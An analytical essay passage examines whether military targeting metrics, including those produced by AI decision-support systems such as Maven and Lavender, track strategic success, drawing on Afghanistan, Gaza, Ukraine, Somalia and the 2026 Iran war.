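| Suicide bombings that failed | 42% | 48% |

Total attacks rose by 6%, but Wilner argues that the total is the wrong measure. Suicide bombings take planning and expertise, and after the killings the Taliban carried out fewer of them and more simple shootings. Their improvised bombs also failed more often. If we assume the attacks were independent, the increase in bomb failures is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02), but the fall in suicide bombings could be (p ≈ 0.10).

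Wilner had no comparison group. Mullah Dadullah, the most important of the four men, died on May 12, 2007, a time of year when fighting usually increases with the warmer weather, so the killings may not explain the rise in attacks. The next leader died four weeks later, and Wilner seems to count about a week of attacks twice, once as after the first death and once as before the second.

After Dadullah's death, suicide bombers also chose easier targets. Soldiers, police or guards made up 11 of 13 known targets before his death and 4 of 10 afterward. This shift was better for coalition troops but worse for Afghan officials and civilians. Abrahms and Mierau found a similar shift toward civilians.

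The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, responded to Dadullah's death by keeping central leaders out of southern Afghanistan, giving district commanders more control over strategy and discouraging cults of personality. Wilner treats this as evidence of fear and low morale. It probably was, but the changes also made the group less dependent on any one man. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had adapted similarly the year before.

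Schroden agrees that targeting worked against al-Qaeda, whose core in Afghanistan and Pakistan lost much of its size and influence. The Taliban grew almost continuously, even though American forces killed thousands of their commanders and perhaps 10,000 or more fighters. Schroden attributes the difference to structure. Al-Qaeda was small, hierarchical and mostly foreign, while the Taliban were 30 to 50 times as numerous, decentralized and entirely Afghan. Haymaker's staff were less positive about the results against al-Qaeda, but they were describing its presence in two provinces.

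Schroden blames an operational model "centered on lethality". He argues that it left out everyone who was not an enemy, and that it came from theories about destroying physical systems such as power grids, which cannot recruit replacements as insurgents do. He concludes that the raids were counterproductive, though the Taliban's growth alone cannot prove this.

Individual cases show how targeting could create enemies. Early in the war, a business rival falsely denounced Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar, as a militant. American forces bombed his home and killed several of his relatives, and he became a formidable insurgent leader. *The Hardest Place* (2021), a *Studies in Intelligence* review of Wesley Morgan's book about Kunar's Pech Valley, also says night raids made matters worse there.

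A defender of the raids can argue that the United States lost the war for reasons no targeting campaign could fix. In December 2010 General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Taliban could attack from Pakistan and then retreat there to recover. Schroden described the results of training Afghan forces as lackluster. It is plausible that the raids held the Taliban back as long as they lasted, and that the government fell in August 2021 because American forces were leaving. In that case the raids gave the Afghan government time, but the time was useful only if the government was becoming able to survive without American forces, which commanders could not judge from a count of jackpots.

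## AI targeting systems: what they score and what has been checked

American raids in Afghanistan depended on analysts who studied each suspect before a team went after him. Decision-support software now does much of that work by gathering intelligence and identifying possible targets. Officers still approve the strikes, but the software influences which targets they see and how many they can review in a day.

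### From detection to approval

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how an operator uses it. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The operator selects one and compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, with help from an algorithm that ranks them. The operator can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Large language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns among thousands of detections.

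RUSI, a British defense institute, says in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that AI tools can also estimate likely civilian harm and help assess strikes afterward. Each task has its own usual measure of success.

| Task | What developers and forces usually report | Furthest step it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and label objects | Share of objects labeled correctly | None, since no one has fired yet |
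| Combine intelligence | Number of data sources, analysts' time saved | None |
| Rank or propose targets | Time needed to produce an option | None |
| Route targets for approval | Decisions per hour, targets struck per day | Strikes made |
| Assess the strike | Physical damage | Targets hit |

None of these measures reaches the enemy's own attacks, let alone total violence or the political aim.

Detection accuracy is easy to misread because it measures whether a system identifies an object correctly, not whom the object belongs to. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm laborer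 named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success, because there was a vehicle there.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Maven's best-known efficiency figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq War, which more than 2,000 staff supported. Her team interviewed people who had built and used Maven in the army's 18th Airborne Corps and watched one of the corps' exercises.

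The corps achieved this in exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, where no enemy was hiding and no civilians were at risk. The comparison also depends on whom one counts. The Iraq cell that Smith describes had only 25 people, so the figure of 2,000 presumably includes the wider staff who gave it information. A matching count for Maven would add the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped develop it. The saving in labor is probably large, but these counts don't establish a hundredfold reduction.

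Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people split these decisions, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision on average. According to Probasco, the general who championed the project judged its progress by "the efficiency of targeting" instead of software milestones. This let the developers change course, but efficiency is still a measure of performance.

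The other published figures also concern speed. US officials told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000, according to an extract from her book on Maven relayed by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. The last figure may describe capacity more than strikes, since CSIS puts the total for the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran at just over 1,000. Osborn (2026) reports that an air force experiment cut one targeting task from 10 minutes to 10 seconds. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool that uses software agents for the same purpose. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the retired army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi calls time "the most compelling performance metric" for AI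 in targeting.

It is reasonable to judge a tool by these measures rather than by whether the army using it wins the war. But the Pentagon has made much larger commitments to Maven without publishing evidence about anything beyond speed. A March 2026 memorandum obtained by DefenseScoop (2026) made Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. By September, more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The memorandum's stated reason was Maven's importance to a wider effort to connect the services' command systems. A year earlier, the US Government Accountability Office had found in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking that effort's progress toward its goals.

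### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military spoke publicly about the output of its targeting software before the press investigated it. In a 2023 interview, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day, half of which Israeli forces attacked. The system he described, Habsora or "the Gospel", mainly recommends buildings.

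In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published "Lavender" in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They described a system that gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Suspicious traits included changing phones often and sharing a chat group with a known militant. At its peak, the system marked up to 37,000 people. The number depended on where commanders set the threshold, and the officers described pressure from above to find more targets.

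Before relying on the list of 37,000 names, the army reportedly checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to either group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. The officers also said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant.

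The sample tested only whether people belonged to a militant group, not whether killing a junior member at home, along with his neighbors, would bring Israel closer to any of its aims. Like the hamlet grades in Vietnam, Lavender's score was at best an accurate measure of something narrower than progress toward political aims.

The military replied that some of the claims were baseless and that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. The two accounts directly conflict on whether a model scored people and how carefully analysts checked the results, though they differ less than they appear to on whether a computerized list existed.

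In December 2024, a New York Times investigation corroborated the officers' account of looser limits on civilian deaths. It found that an order issued on October 7, 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. The investigation did not corroborate the 20-second reviews or the 90% accuracy rate, which still rest on anonymous testimony.

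In August 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on an Israeli intelligence database of named militants. As of May that year, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths in total. The database figure is a minimum for militants killed, because the other dead may include fighters whom Israel could not name. The military later disputed the figures. An intelligence officer told the reporters that units relabeled people as militants after killing them, much as American officials seem to have overstated the rank of people killed in Pakistan.

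None of this shows how much the software itself contributed, because commanders had loosened the rules and expanded the war at the same time, and an army can bomb heavily without AI.

### Ukraine's price list

Ukraine pays its drone units in points for verified strikes, and its officials discuss the values openly. The scheme, which began in 2024, is called Army of Drones Bonus. Crews submit video of each strike, and staff check it before awarding points. Units can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market. People do the scoring, but the scheme has the form of a reward function, the rule that tells a machine-learning system how good an outcome is:

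unit's reward = sum of (value of each target type × number of verified hits)

Officials and journalists gave the following values during 2025.

| Result shown on video | Points |
|---|---|
| Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Soldier killed | 2, raised to 6, then to 12 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |

The values reflect judgments about the war. A captured soldier is worth ten dead ones, partly because Ukraine can exchange him for a prisoner. Officials raised the value of infantry as Russia relied less on armored columns and more on small groups of men.

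In an invented example, a crew needs five drones on average to destroy a tank and one and a half to kill a soldier. A tank then earns it 8 points per drone, while a soldier earns it 1.3 at the original value, 4 at the second and 8 at the third. The last increase makes the crew indifferent between the two targets, although nobody has ordered it to leave tanks alone.

Crews seem to respond to the points. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as minister for digital transformation, told Politico in April 2025 that the number of soldiers killed had doubled within a month of the reward for a kill rising from 2 points to 6. This before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out other explanations, such as Russia sending more infantry forward that month or crews filming more of their kills, and it doesn't show what the crews stopped doing.

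Video verification prevents the simple invention that made body counts in Vietnam so unreliable, but it doesn't stop crews from chasing points. Soldiers told the BBC's Paul Adams in 2025 that units argued over who had made a hit, and that some attacked vehicles already out of action. Useful work that produces no video, such as forcing a Russian unit to turn back, may also earn no points. Ukraine has since added rewards for reconnaissance and for delivering supplies by robot, but these corrections are made one at a time, after officials notice something missing.

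The market adds a feedback loop, since units with more points get more drones, which they can use to earn more points. This is efficient if high scores reflect skill, but if they reflect a sector with many exposed Russian soldiers and little jamming, the scheme may leave a unit doing harder work short of drones.

In January 2026 Fedorov, by then defense minister, set a target of 50,000 Russian losses a month, hoping Russia could not replace them. The target revives the Vietnam War idea of a crossover point, where losses exceed replacements, but the idea suits this war better. Ukraine is fighting a uniformed army that is trying to seize its territory, so killing that army's soldiers and destroying its vehicles directly helps to stop it. Dead soldiers are also easier to identify than dead insurgents in a village. Even so, a government can keep finding recruits by raising pay.

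The scheme's greatest strength is that outsiders can see and debate the values it assigns to targets. If crews neglect artillery, officials can raise its value the following month. They cannot as easily adjust the values to reflect how strikes affect the chances of peace, because no video will show that effect.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, when US forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab from Baledogle air base. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's comparison of alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures. The last row below is derived from the first two.

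| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum civilian death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 are due to the higher toll per strike.

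The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The share that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but even if the true risk had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Strikes that harmed civilians also killed a similar number of them in both periods, between two and three on average.

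Other changes can explain much of the rise in strikes. Earlier in 2017, President Donald Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

US strikes appear to have roughly doubled before Maven could have had any effect, then risen by another two-thirds. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, or nearly four a month. If Airwars' total of 64 includes the same strikes, about 30 remain for the preceding 16 months, or two a month. This split is approximate because the two organizations may count strikes differently. In the two years after Maven arrived, there were 6.4 strikes a month. Similarly, a report from the Bureau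 of Investigative Journalism, archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, found that strikes in Yemen and Somalia together more than tripled in Trump's first year in office, which was mostly over when Maven arrived.

Some of the harm also came before the software. The Intercept (2019) reports that Amnesty linked the looser mandate to a strike on November 12, 2017, that killed three men who had been irrigating farmland. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot and strike analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 describes poor vetting without mentioning AI. He says that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks, and that commanders relaxed these in Africa.

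Later strikes in Somalia suggest that permission to strike matters more than the ability to find targets. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the think tank New America, which counted 124 strikes in 2025, after Trump had loosened the rules again. That was more than under Presidents George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Joe Biden combined. Biden's administration struck Somalia relatively rarely, even though Maven was already several years old when he took office.

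Estimates of the civilian toll have changed as researchers learned more. Common Dreams (2020) quoted an Airwars minimum of 71 civilians killed since 2007, whereas the new figures imply at least 104 in four years. If investigators paid more attention to the later strikes, the period after Maven's arrival would look worse than the one before it, even if the actual harm to civilians were the same in both.

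In the version published by The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct and a fair answer to people who claim it did, but the data don't rule out a benefit. If the looser rules would have doubled the harm per strike without Maven, and Maven held the increase to a third, it would have saved lives. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and says that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

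Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. But the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have been more accurate there.

### How automation could widen the gap

Automation could separate targeting measures from political aims in several ways. Public evidence supports some of the links and not others.

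| Mechanism | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| More targets of lower value | Many more targets per day; officers' accounts of a movable threshold in Gaza | The additional targets contribute less to the aim |
| Labels from past strikes | Officers' accounts of loose labels in Lavender's training data | New models learn from the dead whom earlier strikes labeled as enemies |
| Less time for review | Goals and tests that shorten decisions; officers' accounts of 20-second checks | Shorter reviews let through more mistakes |
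| Easy counts displace slow ones | US Africa Command reports strikes but not casualties | Automation causes or speeds up the shift |

As with the earlier list of 1,000 candidates, the extra strikes from a longer list may be worthwhile if software has reduced the noise in each score, but not if commanders have only lowered the threshold to keep units busy.

The concern about labels applies differently to Maven and Lavender, the two best-known systems. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* reports that people had marked objects in 150,000 images by December 2017 to train Maven's first detection models. These labels record what objects look like, so past strikes would not directly distort them. Lavender, according to the officers, was trained to recognize a type of person. One source told Abraham that its training data had included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry and civil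 defense workers, because the developers used "Hamas operative" loosely. A model trained on those examples could mark similar people even if it worked as designed.

Retraining a model on strike records could make this worse. Suppose a model marks 1,000 men, of whom 700 are fighters, and a force kills all 1,000 and records them as enemies killed. An intelligence official said the US military recorded unidentified men killed in Afghanistan this way. A new model trained on that record would treat traits common among the 300 others as signs of a fighter, and an audit using the same record would find that the first model had been right every time. No public document shows that an armed force has retrained a model on such records, but keeping them out of the training data, or having someone else verify them first, would be an inexpensive precaution.

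Faster software does not have to shorten human review. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analyzing it before these tools existed. If a target took an hour, that left less than two minutes for analysis. Software that collects the data in a minute would free most of the hour, and a commander could use that time to question the choice of target or to process 20 more. A goal of 1,000 decisions an hour implies processing more targets. The institute RUSI warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions instead of supporting them.

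The fourth mechanism is visible in Somalia today, though software may have little to do with it. US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 by December 3. It stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), a choice officials could have made without Maven. Automation adds pressure because it gives investigators more strikes to examine but does much less to speed up witness interviews. The Pentagon did not accept that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians until a report that became public in August 2026, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

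The offices that might check the systems also face difficulties. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* calls the methods for testing such systems "still emerging". Defense Daily reports that two members of Congress have asked the defense secretary to justify steep cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office and his decision to classify weapons reports that used to be public.

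### What the systems offer

The first argument for these systems is that the manual process worked badly. Before Maven, staff moved targets by hand among eight or nine separate systems, and some consulted paper printouts from terminals in different places. At each transfer, someone could mistype a coordinate or miss a warning. Showing friendly troops, civilian populations and available weapons on one map should prevent some of those errors. Crifasi expects AI to reduce human error in vetting and in matching weapons to targets. He also supports limits on the technology, and cites research that rejected several methods for targeting because their results could not be explained to the commander legally responsible for the strike.

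Speed can also save lives. A mobile missile launcher may be visible for only a few minutes before it fires on a city, and a slow strike against it achieves nothing. Time to decision therefore reflects the aim of a strike better for a launcher than for a junior militant asleep at home, who will usually still be there the next day and whose death may change little.

Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. CSIS writes that the technology can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor or judgment. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with a comparison of civilian harm or wrong targets with and without the system. A better interface also cannot correct bad data. According to RUSI, the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, seems to have resulted from outdated information that people failed to check.

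The strategic criticism would apply even if every strike were accurate and lawful. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Dan Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, while a policy adviser asks "should we?" A lawful strike might anger a country whose help will be needed for a settlement, divide a coalition, or lead local people to stop supplying intelligence. There is no fixed rule for weighing these effects, so this judgment is harder to automate than identifying a vehicle.

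Summers wants to keep the technology, but he argues that Western armed forces cannot maintain their present form of human oversight while targeting at machine speed, so allied governments should agree now which judgments must remain human. He overstates AI's role when he writes that it reaches the verdict itself, since Maven's operators still choose and approve targets. But his argument doesn't depend on that claim. If a policy adviser can properly consider 20 strikes a day and the system proposes 1,000, most will get little political scrutiny even though a person approves each one.

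Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that a targeting system can show that someone is fighting but not why. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military tried to find out why people fought by sending teams to study local society, but the teams' work did not fit the established process, and commanders largely went back to surveillance and strikes. This failure came before current AI, which suggests that better software alone would not have prevented it.

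Summers hopes that the same technology can improve oversight. It could warn a commander that a proposed target belongs to a family involved in peace talks, if someone had entered that information. Predicting whether the strike would ruin the talks is much harder. Developers can collect thousands of labeled images of trucks, but peace talks are rare, and when they fail, the people involved often disagree about why.

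## The 2026 war on Iran as a single case

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The first day's strikes also decapitated the state by killing Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989.

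### From the first strikes to December

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, or about 430 a day. The 13,000 may include Israeli strikes, since US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, put its own total at just over 10,000 on March 25.

On March 8 Iran named Khamenei's son Mojtaba his successor. By then it had fired missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and the Gulf states. It had also attacked merchant ships, which almost stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The September update of *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes how the war then stopped and restarted.

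| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | The two sides agree to a two-week ceasefire, on condition that Iran opens the strait. Iran lets some ships through, then halts traffic over Israeli attacks in Lebanon. |
| April 13 | After talks in Pakistan fail, the United States begins to blockade Iranian ports. |
| June 17 | Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian sign a memorandum to end the fighting and negotiate a final deal within 60 days. The blockade ends the next day. |
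| June 26 to July 8 | Iran attacks ships, the United States strikes Iran, and Trump declares the memorandum "over". |
| July 14 | The blockade resumes. |
| Late August | The United States imposes wide new sanctions. |
| Early September | Both sides exchange attacks again. |

By December neither side had conceded. On December 4 Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The US blockade had redirected at least 163 vessels, and a British naval monitor had recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in the region in November. Trump argued that he needed neither new strikes nor a deal, though he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

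### Aims and results

On the first day of the war, Trump said its purpose was to "eliminate imminent threats from the Iranian regime". He also promised to destroy Iran's missile industry, "annihilate their navy" and stop Iran's allied armed groups from destabilizing the region (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). He urged Iranians to "take over your government", and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also called on them to overthrow their rulers. Before the war, Israel had pressed for action against Iran's missiles and allies as well as its nuclear program.

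| Aim | Position in late 2026 | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the navy | Most of the conventional fleet is gone, but the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel military force, still have small boats and minelayers | Partly met |
| Destroy the missile arsenal and industry | Iran reportedly still had up to 70% of its missiles and 75% of its mobile launchers in May, and was making missiles again by September | Partly met |
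| End the threat from allied armed groups | Hezbollah went back to war with Israel in March, and the Houthis seized part of Yemen's coast in September, though other groups are weaker | Unmet |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Iran has no known weapon, but inspectors have not been able to check the sites bombed in 2025 | Partly met |
| Bring down the government | It remains in power and faces no organized challenge | Unmet |
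| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz (added in March) | Iran still attacks ships and sets conditions for passage | Unmet |

The nuclear judgment is the least certain. Iran had no known nuclear weapon before the war, so its lack of one now is weak evidence of what the strikes achieved.

The aims had begun to change before the first strike. Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran* cites Israeli journalist Amit Segal's account that the two countries had planned a campaign against Iran's missiles for around June 2026, then moved it up after the United States showed interest in a broader attack on the regime. After the first week of the war, Israel began to describe an uprising as something that might come later. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz became an American aim only because the war had closed it, so full success there would only restore the situation of February 27. Trump first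 suggested that the United States would take the main role in keeping the strait open, then wrote on March 20 that other countries would have to guard it. By June he was suggesting that the United States might charge ships a toll.

In August Trump described keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon as "the number one Goal". Yet Central Command's list of 13 target categories, published on April 6, did not include nuclear facilities. The running total of targets therefore barely measured progress toward the aim that Trump ranked first. Vice President JD Vance answered that strikes in June 2025 had already destroyed Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, and that the United States was now denying Iran the money to rebuild it. That strategy is coherent, but its success would have to be measured by Iran's finances and inspectors' reports.

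Officials also disagreed about whether they wanted a settlement. On August 31 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said new sanctions would make Iran "want to make a deal". The next day Trump wrote that he was not trying to force Iran to negotiate.

### The governments' case

The White House statement *America's Unstoppable Momentum in Operation Epic Fury* (March 2026) claims severe damage to Iran's missile forces and naval losses so heavy that no hostile Iranian vessel could threaten vital waterways. The naval losses were real, but the conclusion was wrong, because Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz without a conventional fleet, using drones, mines and small boats.

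The claim about missiles initially had better support. The March edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) cited an analysis that found Iran's missile fire had fallen by 92% by March 10. A commander could reasonably have read this as a measure of effectiveness, since it recorded what the enemy was doing. But if Iran still had about 70% of its missiles in May, the drop in launches overstated the lasting damage, and Iran may have been saving its missiles or temporarily unable to reach its launchers.

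A fair assessment must also compare Iran's arsenal with what it would have been without the war. By February, Iran had reportedly stockpiled more missiles than before the fighting of June 2025. If the arsenal would have kept growing, the strikes achieved more than a comparison with the prewar stockpile suggests. Israel also gained some relief. As of September, it and Iran had not fired directly at each other since their exchange of June 7 and 8, although Israel was still fighting Hezbollah in Lebanon.

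By December, Trump's case rested mainly on the blockade (Stephen N R, 2026, *Trump says US 'kicking the hell out of Iran'*). Iran's annual inflation reached 84% in August, and its currency lost more than a third of its value against the dollar between December 2025 and September 2026. The former US official James Jeffrey argues that the United States can sustain a stalemate relatively easily and that Iran will weaken first. The analyst Esfandyar Batmanghelidj argues that the Iranian government has shifted the cost onto households and firms. If he is right, inflation could keep rising without making a concession more likely. The number of ships turned back is a measure of performance, so it cannot show which of them is right.

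The war has also hurt the United States badly in ways that a total of targets hit doesn't measure. By mid-September, 18 US service members had died, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operations had cost $38 billion as of August 1. According to an April estimate, US forces had used over half of their Patriot and THAAD interceptors, the missiles that defend against attacks like Iran's. Oil cost $108 a barrel on September 10, up from $72 the day before the war.

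### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile reportedly hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. In March the Congressional Research Service reported 168 deaths, but in September it reported "over 150." Klare puts the toll at more than 170.

A preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found that the United States was responsible for the strike and had used outdated targeting information. O'Connor adds that several news organizations have cited US officials who also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In March, 46 senators and 120 representatives asked the Pentagon about the strike, including whether AI had played a part. Some senators asked the Pentagon again in July to finish the investigation, but it had not released its findings by late November.

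The public therefore does not know whether Maven proposed the school, whether analysts had put the site on a list years earlier, when anyone last checked it or who approved it. Outdated information could have caused the same strike without any software. It is also unclear whether haste was to blame. The United States had been building up its forces since late December, so planners probably had weeks to review the targets for the first day, though they may still have had too many to review properly.

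If the missile hit the coordinates it was given, the school was probably counted among the day's 1,000 targets. Larry Lewis, a civilian-harm researcher who studied drone strikes in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it only copies existing tasks. He thinks checking the result afterward matters more than the choice between human and machine.

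### Speed, scale and victory

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026) that the conflict would test the limits of protecting civilians. In November he told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success. In his view, "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory", and the war then surprised them.

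Officials' statements give this some support. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The White House described the early destruction as "overwhelming victories".

But governments also quote impressive numbers to keep up support for a war, so such statements are weak evidence of what leaders believed. On March 14 Trump wrote that Iran could easily send a drone or drop a mine in the strait "no matter how badly defeated they are". He evidently understood within two weeks that destroying Iran's forces would not by itself reopen the strait. Yet he still called Iran defeated, which is close to the confusion that Feldstein describes.

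The best evidence for Feldstein's argument dates from July. O'Connor cites an Axios report in which sources said Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor compares this to remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan. If the report is accurate, a force that measured its progress by the list would have thought it was nearly finished. Yet Iran was attacking ships that month, and two months earlier it reportedly still had most of its mobile launchers. A list can contain only what analysts have located, and Iran's most useful weapons were small, mobile or hidden underground.

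This failure can happen without a software fault, and former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. The critic Gary Marcus argues that generative AI is unsuited to strategy because it copes badly with new situations and tends to flatter its users (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*). That may be a good reason to keep it out of war planning, but he only imagines that officials relied on it for strategy.

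### Why the state survived its leader

The studies of militant groups are a poor guide to what happens when a head of state dies. A militant who succeeds a dead leader often has to win his followers' recognition while hiding from the same drones. Iran's constitution has an elected body of clerics, the Assembly of Experts, choose the supreme leader, so Mojtaba Khamenei had a legal claim to obedience when he took office eight days after his father's death. Jordan's argument that bureaucracies outlast their leaders should apply even more strongly to a government with ministries, military ranks and a payroll.

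In March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. His replacement served for five months before Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, took over in August. Rezaei said in December that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed, according to Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026). The council still had a head who could set terms to the United States after Larijani's death.

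Mojtaba Khamenei was reportedly badly injured in the strike that killed his father. He has not appeared in public since and reportedly sends handwritten orders by courier. Militant leaders in Pakistan similarly gave up their phones, and Rigterink found that such leaders lost control of their fighters. Observers disagree about whether the public quarrels between Iranian officials who favor negotiation and those who oppose it reflect a loss of control.

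If they do, the killing may have made a settlement harder, since a deal needs someone who can enforce it. But the June memorandum seems to have failed partly because the two sides read it differently. Iran thought it had won the right to control traffic in the strait. Ali Khamenei might have read it the same way, or might never have agreed to it.

Other explanations do not involve succession. Iranian security forces had crushed mass protests in January, killing thousands, and remained willing to use force, so no organized opposition was ready to take advantage of the strikes. China and Russia also helped Iran. The Lowy Institute's *How Trump got Iran wrong* lists satellite images and a chemical used to make missile fuel from China, and drones and targeting intelligence from Russia. Matthew Turpin, in the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* (2026), points instead to how the Trump administration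 made decisions.

It is also too early to call the attempt a final failure. Israeli officials reportedly said in March that the government's collapse could take a year. Price objected to judging decapitation after two years, and only nine months have passed in Iran. But the longer the government lasts, the harder it will be to attribute any eventual fall to a strike in February 2026 rather than to sanctions or the government's own mistakes.

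### Four explanations for one result

Over-optimization may explain the gap between 13,000 targets and so few fully achieved aims. But leaders who watched the right indicators could have had the same result if air power could not achieve their aims, if the aims kept changing or if the plan was poor. One war provides no comparison group, so only records of what officials knew and when can help separate these explanations.

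| Explanation | Documents that would support it | Documents that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad measure | Briefings that presented target totals as progress, and decisions that relied on them | Briefings that gave equal weight to shipping and surviving launchers |
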